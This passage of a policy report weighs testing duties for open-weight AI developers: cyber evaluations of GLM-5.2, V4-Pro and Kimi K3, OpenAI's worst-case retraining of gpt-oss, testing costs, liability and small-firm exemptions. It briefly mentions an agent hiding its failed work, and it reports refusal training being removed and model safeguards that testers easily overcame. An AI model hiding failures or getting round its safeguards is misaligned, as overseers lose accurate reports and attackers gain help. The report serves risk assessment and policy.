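AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Estimates for general ability are similar. Epoch AI put the gap at about four months in May 2026, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

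AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how well the models would do against a well-protected company. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability. The result also doesn't show how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

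Tests of a newer open model suggest that those advances widened the gap again, at least on difficult attacks. In November 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model but still behind the leading American ones. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly examined its successor, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test scored models on how far they got towards exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, TechInformed reported, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of its choice in the browser, while the strongest comparison models did so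 on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 did, however, complete a simulated network attack.

This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, whereas the public can use them only with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block the testers' requests for help with attacks. For a criminal who can't get past the American safeguards, the open model may be the most useful one available, even though it is much weaker.

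Price matters too. At advertised prices, a full run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could try V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

The 2024 conclusion therefore needs revising at steps 4 and 6. Open models can now carry out parts of long attacks in simulations, though this doesn't show that criminals have used them that way. The assumption that defenders have better tools still holds, but their lead is only months long and helps only those who use it. A hospital that takes a year to replace its software gets little from a six-month head start. Another open model may still have a low marginal risk if it only matches the models people can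 already download, but the method no longer supports a low rating for every open model.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

To apply the method, a developer has to test both the model it plans to publish and the version a determined attacker would make from it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The company retrained gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed that the attacker had expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

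The team first trained the model to stop refusing, after which it complied with almost all unsafe requests and kept its general ability. For biology, they also trained it on specialist data and on searching the web. They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

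| Comparison | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests, against o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, against o3 | Similar on average |
| SecureBio's tests, against the open model DeepSeek R1 with web access | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Professional hacking puzzles, against o3 | Worse |
| Simulated networks, without hints | No successes, the same as o3 |

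The cyber training used 264 hacking puzzles and barely helped. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but wouldn't substantially advance what attackers could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

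Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. In the biology tests, they also compared it with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. If few attackers could do that, the comparison made releasing gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training data were also limited. A patient attacker might collect better data or use methods invented after the release.

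OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open model should include the ways malicious people could feasibly modify it. A closed developer, such as the company of 5,000, could skip some of this testing if it kept its weights secure and offered no retraining service. Few laboratories of 40 people could copy OpenAI's study in full, since it used OpenAI's own training systems and unpublished data, but such laboratories would still learn more from a smaller version than from testing only the model they plan to release.

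### When the baseline moves

Marginal risk has a weakness that grows with the number of releases. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year with existing tools, and a regulator permits any open release that would raise the number by no more than 10%. Eight developers each publish a model that raises the number by exactly 10% over the level left by the previous release. All eight pass, yet the yearly total is now

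100 × 1.1^8 ≈ 214.

Each release became part of the baseline for the next. If the regulator had kept comparing with the original 100 attacks, the second release would have failed, because it brought the total to 121. Wallace and colleagues similarly advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of small advances could make open models highly dangerous without any single large step.

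The moving baseline also creates a bad incentive, because once one developer publishes a dangerous model without testing it, every later developer of a similar model can claim to add no danger. The European Code's security exemption also compares a model with those already published, but the comparison is easier to justify there because the exemption covers only protection against theft. A new open release can add danger even if it is no more capable than existing models, for instance by being cheaper to run or easier to modify.

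Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend, but they also suggest that an open model well below the closed frontier needs only lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation. These recommendations can conflict. If the closed frontier is dangerous enough, a model six months behind it may also be dangerous, and would count as "well below" only because the frontier has advanced. A fixed limit on what a model can do after hostile retraining would avoid this problem. The limit would need to change only when society's defences changed, for instance if every company that makes DNA to order began checking its orders for dangerous sequences.

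Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that the method covers only known kinds of harm, so it can't replace exploratory research. They also noted that it doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. A developer has a good reason to skip some expensive follow-up tests once it has run enough tests to show that a model adds little risk.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

The case for extra testing would be weaker if open developers could build safeguards that users couldn't remove. The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because retraining can easily undo a model's refusals but can't recover knowledge it never had.

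In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of the training data in several stages. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training the model. It also removed many harmless documents. The resulting models knew much less about biological threats. Tse and colleagues cite this as one of several studies in which filtered models resisted hostile retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, without losing ability on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and Casper worked on both the experiments and the later review, so the review is not independent.

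OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been reduced in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had no substantial effect. The two results are compatible, since halving the data on a subject still leaves a model a great deal to learn from. Casper and colleagues think the success of filtering may depend on how the developer does it, but say that companies often publish too little detail for a precise comparison.

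Even when filtering works, a user can give the model the missing information or let it search the web. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for general tendencies such as offensive language. It may be a poor fit for hacking, because attacking a system takes mostly the same knowledge as defending it.

Filtering costs a small laboratory little compared with training, but the laboratory must decide to do it before training begins. A rule that applies only at release comes too late to encourage it. A filtered model still needs testing. OpenAI learned that its own filtering had made little difference only by removing the model's refusals and measuring the capabilities that remained.

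### What testing came with the open releases of 2026?

The public evidence on four leading open-weight releases of 2026 is uneven.

| Release | Who tested it | When | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | AISI | After release | Cyber ability 4 to 7 months behind closed models; safeguards hardly hindered the tests |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | AISI | After release | Weaker than GLM-5.2 on long attacks; occasional refusals that the testers easily overcame |
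| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | UK AISI and CAISI | After its launch as a service, before the planned release of the weights | Ahead of GLM-5.2 on cyber tests; no resistance to requests for help with attacks |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Security partners chosen by Z.ai | Before release of the weights | No results in Z.ai and Concordia AI's account |

The three government tests covered only cyber ability, not biological weapons, and they measured what the models could do more or less as released. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested for both and retrained the model as an attacker might. That made the study stricter than any of the three government tests, although OpenAI was testing its own model.

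A staged release can give outsiders time to test a model before its weights are public, as happened with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the two institutes published their assessment in between. In Just Security, a former US diplomat contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1, which CAISI tested within a week of its release but whose test results stayed inside the government for months. But eleven days is very little time to correct a serious fault, and a developer with no safety conditions for publishing its weights may publish them whatever the testers find.

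Z.ai described a more cautious process for GLM-5.3 in August. Citing the danger of misuse, it let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Testing in this order can still affect the decision to publish. However, this is the developer's own account, and outsiders need the results to judge whether the evaluations were demanding.

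### Which duties end when the weights are public?

Whether open developers should test less is a question about the period before release, when they hold the only copies of their models and can run any test that a closed developer can. Which duties they can still perform after others have downloaded the weights is a separate question.

| Duty | Company with an API | Laboratory after publishing its weights |
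|---|---|---|
| Red-team and explore the model | Can test the version customers use | Can test its own copy, but not every modified version |
| Watch for misuse | Can examine requests | Sees only public copies, reports from others and use on services that cooperate |
| Block a dangerous user | Can close the account | Cannot block anyone who has a copy |
| Correct a fault | Can update the model for everyone | Can publish a new version that users may ignore |
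| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Can stop only its own downloads |
| Mark text or images as made by AI | Can add a mark on its servers | Cannot stop users from removing the mark |
| Protect the weights from theft | Must continue | Has nothing left to protect |
| Report serious incidents | Can use its own records | Can report only what it hears about |

De Gregorio argues that no developer can prevent people from modifying a model they run on their own machines, so a law requiring developers to do so effectively bans open release. He would move duties such as marking AI-made content to the firms that build products with the model. Some monitoring can move to the websites that distribute models and the companies that host them for customers. Kapoor and colleagues note that a specialised hosting company knows which model it is running and could cooperate with the developer. This monitoring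 would not cover people who run private copies. Tse and colleagues add that a model's restrictions on use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

A regulator should excuse the laboratory from duties it cannot perform, as it would any company that published its weights, whatever its size. But the danger those duties would have reduced remains. A company that keeps its weights private can release a model with some remaining doubts, watch how people use it and intervene if the doubts prove justified. The laboratory has to settle the same doubts before release, publish in stages, or accept that it can't correct a mistake. Each duty it can no longer perform after publication is therefore a reason to test more beforehand.

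Some testing remains useful after a laboratory publishes a model's weights. The laboratory can repeat its worst-case tests on its own copy when somebody invents a better method of retraining. If the model proves more dangerous than expected, the laboratory can't recall it, but it can warn the people who would have to defend against it and hold back a successor with the same fault.

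## What does the testing cost, and who should pay for it?

An open release calls for extra testing, and the laboratory in the opening case has less money to spare for it than the company does. How much that matters depends on the test, because some cost a few dollars to run and others cost almost $2 million.

### Running and building benchmarks

Agents are expensive to test because they take many steps on each task and the tester pays for every step. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects the costs of 242 runs from a public leaderboard. Running one agent through a set of the leaderboard's benchmarks cost a median of about $800. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives costs for a wider range of tests.

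| Benchmark | What one run covers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | An agent repairs 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | An agent does general research and office tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | An agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | An agent reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The people who wrote the article campaign for developers to share their test results, so they have a reason to stress how much repeated testing costs. But many of their figures come from the benchmarks' own papers, and their total for the leaderboard is close to Ndzomga's.

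A single run is also unreliable. On one customer-service benchmark, success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when testers required eight consistent successes. The leaderboard's organisers spent about $40,000 running nine benchmarks on nine models once each. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model. Developers also test unfinished versions, and *EarlyEval* (2026) warns that many can't afford to do this often because it takes dozens of runs at several hundred dollars each.

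Testers can save money by running fewer tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) puts the cost of running the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark at about $225, and the cost of running a fifth of its tasks at $41 to $80. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and left the agents' ranking nearly unchanged.

That method suits a customer choosing between agents better than a regulator looking for danger. Estimates of the agents' actual scores became much less accurate, and a regulator needs to know what a model can do, not only whether it beats another model. It also discards the tasks that most agents fail, which are the ones most likely to reveal a new ability.

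Most of these benchmarks measure how well models do useful work, not whether they can help with weapons. But a run on AISI's simulated networks, mentioned earlier, costs $85, which suggests that some tests of dangerous abilities cost no more than these benchmarks.

Building a test costs far more than running one. METR (2026) estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says he was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from serious, unpublished flaws. He would have had to buy them on a market where governments also bid, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty. Canal has a commercial interest in evaluations, and one AI company dismissed his concern, saying its model could find new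 flaws itself.

### A trial with 153 people

A benchmark can show that a model answers questions about viruses well, but not whether a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers paid them by the hour to attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet, and the others could also use leading models with their safety filters switched off.

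In the group with models, 5.2% of people completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without them. So few people finished that the researchers estimated the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled results from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

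The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR. Four people would be a tenth of the laboratory's staff. Someone who helped run the trial wrote METR's account, and he wants more trials like it, so he has a reason to present the cost as manageable. He considers a shortage of skilled organisers a bigger obstacle than money.

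Most of the cost is fixed, because adding another model is easy once the organisers have recruited the participants, so a shared trial is much cheaper per model. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, describes such an arrangement, in which it funds a wet-lab study jointly with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Both organisations funded the trial by Hong and colleagues. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design.

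Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running, so no firm could run a trial for every release. METR proposes a trial about every six months, covering several models, with benchmarks in between. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten their safeguards after a release if the next trial reveals a problem. The company with an API can do that, but the laboratory can't, so it would have to delay its release until the next trial or rely on cheaper tests.

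### Staff and outside evaluators

Brundage estimated that a large company could meet the systemic-risk rules in the second draft of the European Code by adding one programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer, if it already took reasonable steps to assess and reduce major risks. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $900,000 a year. Brundage wants dangerous models tested, but he also criticised the draft's reporting as inefficient, so he was not simply defending the draft.

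Brundage's estimate excludes the draft's target for elicitation, which he thought could force companies to nearly double their engineering staff. It also assumes that a testing programme already exists, so it doesn't cover the cost of starting one. A laboratory with no testers must first build that programme, and three people may be far too few.

Few fees for outside evaluators are public. Besides the fee, the developer has to provide access and staff time, and may have to delay the release. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Companies give this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that evaluators therefore have to "stay on their good side". An evaluator that the developer also pays has another reason to be lenient.

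### Paperwork

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to it every quarter. It estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this is 333 hours each. At the wage California's economists used for lawyers, $100.61 an hour, that would cost each company about $33,500 a year.

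Trade groups whose members might have had to report said 5,000 hours was much too low. Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also suspects officials underestimate such costs. But he cites federal auditors who found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, while another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

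In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At the same lawyers' wage, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000.

Those figures are weak evidence. Rinehart opposed the bill, and nobody had checked the chatbots' answers against a real company's records. He also used the bill's June 2025 text, before New York dropped the audits and adopted California's revenue threshold, so the laboratory would need far fewer hours under the final law.

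ACT's (2024) response to the first draft of the European Code gave no figures for the burden on small firms, but it asked for ready-made templates, which would reduce the hours spent on paperwork without affecting any test. According to the available estimates, paperwork costs much less than a team of testers or a trial with human participants, so the shorter reports in the final Code probably save a small firm only a modest part of its costs.

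### The same bill for three firms

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a full testing programme costs $2 million a year whoever runs it.

| Yearly revenue | Testing bill | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | 10% |
| $500 million | $2 million | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | $2 million | 0.01% |

The smallest firm pays a share of its revenue for testing that is a thousand times larger than the biggest firm's share. If the smallest firm's profit before testing is less than 10% of revenue, the cost of testing turns that profit into a loss. This difference in burden is the strongest economic reason for helping small firms, and it applies to any duty that costs every firm about the same.

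Comparing the cost of testing with revenue overstates the burden on firms that rely on investors' money. For MiniMax, the Chinese developer described earlier, the $2 million bill would have been 2.5% of its 2025 revenue but only 0.6% of its costs that year.

A developer subject to these duties has already paid to train its model. *SB 53 FAQs* cites expert estimates that a training run at California's threshold costs "in the high tens of millions of dollars". If the run costs $80 million, the $2 million testing bill adds 2.5%. A firm that can raise $80 million for computing can probably raise another $2 million for testing, especially if its investors know about the duty in advance.

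This comparison will become less favourable as training gets cheaper. At the lowest rate of progress considered earlier, an equally capable model would cost $3.7 million to train after three years. Testing would then add 54% to the cost of training unless it became cheaper too.

### Ten per cent of research hours

The second draft's target for exploratory research was a percentage of research hours, so it didn't create the same problem. Ten per cent is about two full-time posts in a laboratory with 20 researchers and 100 in a company with 1,000. At $300,000 a post, the laboratory would pay $600,000 a year and the company $30 million.

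The 10% target already adjusted to a firm's size before the drafters set it at zero for small firms. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included a size principle meant to help firms with "fewer financial resources" than those at the frontier, and a flat 10% would have done that. It would even have been generous to the laboratory, which would have assigned a fiftieth as many people as the company to look for unknown dangers in an equally capable model.

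The best remaining reason for the zero is that a tiny team may achieve nothing useful. Two people are unlikely to know enough about biology, hacking and the inner workings of models, and they may lack the computing power for long experiments. In the biology trial, four people needed over a year to answer one question. If two researchers found nothing, the laboratory would have wasted $600,000 that it could have spent on running known tests properly.

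This argument depends on how the number of discoveries grows with the size of the team. Suppose each researcher has a 10% chance of noticing a particular hidden behaviour within a year, independently of the others. Then

chance that a team of n researchers notices it = 1 − 0.9^n.

A team of two researchers has a 19% chance of noticing it, a team of ten has a 65% chance, and a team of 100 is almost certain to. The first two researchers add 19 percentage points, while the last two on a team of 100 add almost nothing. On these assumptions, having no researchers means going without the posts that would have been most productive.

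The zero makes sense only if a team finds nothing until it reaches some minimum size. That may be true of trials with people, but it isn't true of all exploratory research, because one patient researcher can read an agent's records and notice that it hides its failed work.

Even where testing needs a minimum team size, the draft exempted too many developers. An SME can have up to 249 staff. If half of them are researchers, 10% of their hours equals about 12 full-time posts, three times the size of the team that ran the biology trial. A large open-source developer with 1,000 researchers would have had 100 posts, so the minimum doesn't justify exempting it either. A rule based on minimum team size would have excused only the smallest teams, or let them combine their hours with other firms'.

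### When is a test worth its cost?

The sums so far show who can afford a test, but not whether anyone should run it. In economic terms, a test is worth doing when the expected harm it averts exceeds its cost:

chance of a disaster × share of that chance the test removes × size of the harm > cost of the test.

Suppose an untested model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that does $10 billion in damage. A $2 million testing programme would halve that chance by letting the developer find the danger and then fix it or cancel the release. The expected harm averted is 0.001 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $5 million, so the programme is worth its cost. For a speech-transcription program with a 1 in 10 million chance of the same disaster, the expected harm averted is only $500, so the programme would be a waste of money.

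If the laboratory and the company have equally dangerous models and the tests cost the same, the tests are worth running for both or for neither, regardless of revenue.

A firm's size can still affect the benefit and cost of testing. A company with more users may do more harm if its model fails. A small firm may also pay more for the same work, because it has to hire consultants. Rinehart gives a market rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants, while California's economists assumed an average of $56.40 for staff doing a risk assessment. If every part of the laboratory's programme cost 2.6 times as much, the total would be about $5.2 million, slightly more than the benefit. Any firm facing that price, including a rich one, should then skip the programme because it would cost more than it was worth.

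The least reliable number in the comparison is the chance of a disaster. If it is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the $2 million programme averts only $500,000 of expected harm and isn't worth its cost. Many disputes about testing are about this number. Cheap tests are easier to defend because they can be worth running even if the chance is tiny. For example, benchmarks that cost $36,000 and remove only a tenth of the danger still avert $40,000 of expected harm when the chance is 1 in 25,000.

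### Firms too poor to pay for the harm

A developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused would have a financial reason to run every worthwhile test. But a court can't collect more than the developer owns. If the damage could exceed that amount, the developer has no financial reason to consider the excess, so it takes too little care. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem.

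For such a firm, the financial benefit of testing is

chance of a disaster × share of that chance the test removes × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets.

In the earlier example, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. If the company has $50 billion in assets, the testing programme saves it an expected $5 million in damages, well above the programme's $2 million cost. If the laboratory has $20 million in assets, it can't pay more than that in damages, so its expected saving is only 0.0005 × $20 million = $10,000. A laboratory that thought only about money would skip the programme, even though the programme is worth $5 million to the public. On the same reasoning, so would any firm with less than $4 billion in assets.

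The less a firm could pay after a disaster, the less the threat of liability will motivate it to test, and the more useful a rule requiring tests becomes. A firm's limited wealth is therefore a reason against exempting it from testing. Legislators could instead require the firm to carry insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to ask for tests.

In practice, developers have other reasons to be careful. The laboratory's founders may care about the public, their careers or criminal charges, and customers may refuse to buy an untested model. The problem also affects large firms, because a severe pandemic could do more damage than the richest company could pay for. Even a rich developer might escape paying if nobody could prove its model had contributed to the disaster. Shavell's argument therefore supports testing duties for large companies too, although liability starts to fail at a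 much lower level of harm for small ones.

The revenue thresholds in California, New York and Illinois have a serious problem. They exempt smaller frontier developers from the framework duty and the civil fines, which leaves mainly liability and reputation as reasons to test, and liability gives the firms with the fewest assets the weakest reason.

### Lost models and public money

The main reply is that the comparison leaves out a possible loss to the public. A $2 million bill may lead the laboratory to abandon the model, and the public would then lose whatever the model would have provided, such as a tool for a neglected language or competition for a large company. A rich firm is unlikely to abandon a valuable model over the same bill, so the developer's means do matter to the comparison.

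Suppose the model would be worth $50 million to the public, and there is a 30% chance that the laboratory will drop it if it has to pay for the tests. If the laboratory drops the model, the public loses the $50 million but avoids all $10 million of the expected harm from an untested release, for a net loss of $40 million. If it runs the tests, they avert $5 million of harm and cost $2 million, for a net gain of $3 million.

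| Rule | Expected result compared with an exemption |
|---|---|
| Exempt the laboratory | 0 |
| Require the tests and make the laboratory pay | 0.7 × $3 million − 0.3 × $40 million = −$9.9 million |
| Require the tests and pay for them with public money | +$3 million |

On these invented numbers, exempting the laboratory is better than making it pay for the test, but public funding is better than both. Defenders of exemptions are right that requiring a worthwhile test can do harm if the cost stops a laboratory from releasing a useful model. But that harm comes from charging a firm that can't pay, and public funding can avoid it while still getting the model tested.

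The result depends heavily on how likely it is that the laboratory will abandon the model. If the chance is below about 7%, making the laboratory pay is better than exempting it. The result also depends on the model's value to the public. If that value is less than the $10 million of harm expected from an untested release, the public gains when the laboratory abandons the model. A legislator who exempts small firms to protect innovation should therefore have some evidence that the tests would stop useful models, not only that they are expensive.

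Public funding has drawbacks too. If taxpayers cover the whole bill, a developer can profit from a dangerous model without paying for the tests it needs, and more firms may build such models. It would also be hard to justify a grant to a laboratory with €2 billion in the bank. Requiring developers to pay part of the cost would reduce the first problem, and means-testing would solve the second.

The case for public money is strongest when other developers can use the results. A new biology benchmark or a trial with 153 people can inform decisions about many models, so no single firm has enough reason to pay for it. A laboratory should pay, if it can, for tests of how its own safeguards fail, because the results mostly concern that laboratory. Public money can also make evaluators more independent, because they would not need fees from the firms they examine. But they would still need access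 to the models, and while that access is voluntary, developers can refuse evaluators they dislike.

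## What happened when other rules spared small firms?

The case for helping a small laboratory pay for its tests depended partly on a guess that the cost might make it abandon a useful model. AI regulation is too new to provide much evidence on this, but other industries have had lighter rules for small firms for decades. Their experience offers evidence on whether small firms did more harm for the same amount of activity, whether uniform rules drove them out of the market, whether firms stayed small to escape a rule, and whether large firms gained from strict rules.

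### The theory of exemptions

Part of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for every firm, while the benefit usually grows with the amount of activity the rule covers. Applying the rule to a tiny firm can therefore cost more than it achieves. The law professor Steven Bradford turns this into a formula in *Does Size Matter?* (2004). In the simplest case, a regulator should exempt a firm if

size < fixed cost ÷ (benefit per unit of size − variable cost per unit of size).

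Suppose a rule makes workshops rent a filter for $10,000 a year. For each tonne of goods produced, running the filter costs $5 and prevents $25 of pollution damage. The formula gives a cut-off of 10,000 ÷ (25 − 5) = 500 tonnes a year. Below that output, the filter costs more than the damage it prevents.

Brock and Evans (1985) had already shown in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* that if large firms can comply at a lower cost per unit, lighter rules for small firms can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off. They also warned, as Bradford later did, that lighter rules can keep inefficient small firms in business and encourage larger ones to shrink.

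Richard Pierce, another law professor, argued against such exemptions in 1998. He thought small businesses caused a disproportionate share of the harms that regulation tries to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Bradford replies that the extra harm lowers the cut-off but doesn't remove it. If small workshops were dirtier, so that the filter prevented $55 of damage per tonne there, the cut-off would fall to 10,000 ÷ (55 − 5) = 200 tonnes, and a workshop producing ten tonnes would still not be worth regulating.

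The exemption also costs money, because the regulator must check who qualifies. If checking costs $3,000 a year for each workshop, the cut-off in the original example falls from 500 tonnes to 350. Bradford accepts that the best rule may have no exemption if checking is expensive enough.

He also rejects the common argument that a rule is too strict if it would close small firms. If applying the rule does more good than it costs, counting the lost business, the firm should comply, merge or close. In one of his examples, a rule costs each of five small firms 100 and produces a benefit of 90 at each, which would favor exempting them if they had to stay separate. But if they can merge for 50 and then comply together for 350, the total cost is 400 and the benefit is 450. Small AI laboratories could get some of the same saving by sharing testers, without merging.

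These calculations all assume that the firm's output is fixed. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) models firms that change their output in response to the exemption. Suppose a tonne causes $30 of damage without the filter and $5 with it, and a workshop making 600 tonnes cuts its output to 499 to escape the rule. The damage it causes rises from $3,000 to $14,970. If its former customers buy the other 101 tonnes from a second exempt workshop, the total reaches $18,000, because all 600 tonnes are now made without the filter.

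However, shrinking can also help. If the filter prevented only $2 of the $30 of damage per tonne, the workshop would cause $16,800 of damage at 600 tonnes with the filter and $14,970 at 499 tonnes without it. Shrinking would then reduce the harm, provided that nobody else replaced the lost output. Kaplow concludes that higher compliance costs do not always justify a more generous exemption, because those costs also discourage harmful production. Whether an exemption did more good than harm therefore depends on the case.

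### Small airlines

For many years the United States had one set of safety rules for large airlines (Part 121) and another for air taxis and for commuter airlines flying small aircraft on regular routes (Part 135). The main argument for keeping the rules separate was economic. *Commuter and Large Air Carriers* (1995) warned that stricter rules could force some commuter airlines to cut services or close, leaving small towns with fewer flights.

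The small operators had more accidents than larger carriers. The US Congress's audit office compared the two groups by hours flown (GAO, 1984). *Absolute Zero* (Darby, 2012) reported 2011 figures from a later comparison by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

| Period | Operators under the separate rules | Accident rate compared with large airlines |
|---|---|---|
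| 1980–82 | Air taxis | About 18 times as high |
| 1980–82 | Small aircraft on commuter services | About 7 times as high |
| Early 1990s | Commuter airlines | Twice as high |
| 2011 | Scheduled airlines still under Part 135 | 2.3 times as high |

These ratios don't measure the effect of the lighter rules alone. Commuter flights are short, so they fit more take-offs and landings into each hour. Comparing by hours therefore makes them look worse than comparing by departures, which is how the ratio of 2.3 was calculated. By 2011 most large commuter aircraft had left the commuter group, and NTSB notes that a majority of scheduled Part 135 operators are based in Alaska, where flying is hard under any rules. GAO found it difficult to blame any accident on a single cause.

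According to the NTSB, commuter airlines had a quarter as many accidents per departure in 1993 as in 1980, after the government revised their rules and the industry made its own changes. Most of this improvement came while commuter airlines were still under a separate standard from larger airlines. But a safety gap between the two remained, and five fatal accidents in one year made it a public issue.

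In 1994 NTSB staff interviewed managers, pilots, flight attendants and mechanics at 21 commuter airlines and held a three-day public forum. Interviews can show where practices are weak, but not how many accidents a rule would prevent. The resulting recommendations covered differences between the two standards, including crew training and how airlines counted flight time. The campaign for "one level of safety" largely succeeded. Since 20 March 1997, scheduled passenger aircraft with ten or more seats have flown under Part 121.

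An airline with two 19-seat aircraft must now follow the same basic rules as one with hundreds of jets. The lighter standard still applies to aircraft with nine seats or fewer, where fewer people can die in one crash. The rules scale with risk, which makes them more like a threshold based on an AI model's capability than one based on its developer's sales.

The warning about lost services is harder to check. Accident statistics can't show whether it was right, because airlines stop appearing in them once they close. If a town lost its flights, some passengers would have driven instead, and any resulting road deaths would need to be counted too.

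### Small factories and workplaces

Air pollution rules in the United States often spared small factories in practice, because inspectors rarely visited them. The usual reason is the cost of inspections. According to a study by the research organisation RAND, quoted on the environmental law blog Legal Planet (2021), workplace injury and death rates are higher at small establishments, but checking them all is extremely costly.

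The economists Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson studied the effects on industry in 2000. Kaplow cites their evidence that production shifted to new, small, rarely inspected plants, as his theory predicts, and that this made the air worse. Bradford quotes them as saying that regulation encouraged "small, relatively dirty (unregulated) plants". Small plants were dirtier and more numerous partly because regulators left them alone.

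Researchers in China found that small manufacturers, which regulators watched less closely, were an important source of pollution. In 2015, the government decided to shut down small businesses that contributed far more than their share of water pollution.

Where pollution rules did apply, they seem to have kept some small plants from opening. *Pollution Regulation as a Barrier to the Formation of Small Manufacturing Establishments*, a study for the US Small Business Administration, compared the creation of small and large plants in three periods. According to Bradford, a journal article by Thomas Dean and colleagues with almost the same title found a lasting deterrent to small plants, not just a cost of adjusting to new rules. The agency's study counted plants because it had no data on small independent firms. A small plant can belong to a large company, so the study is weaker evidence about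 small businesses than it looks.

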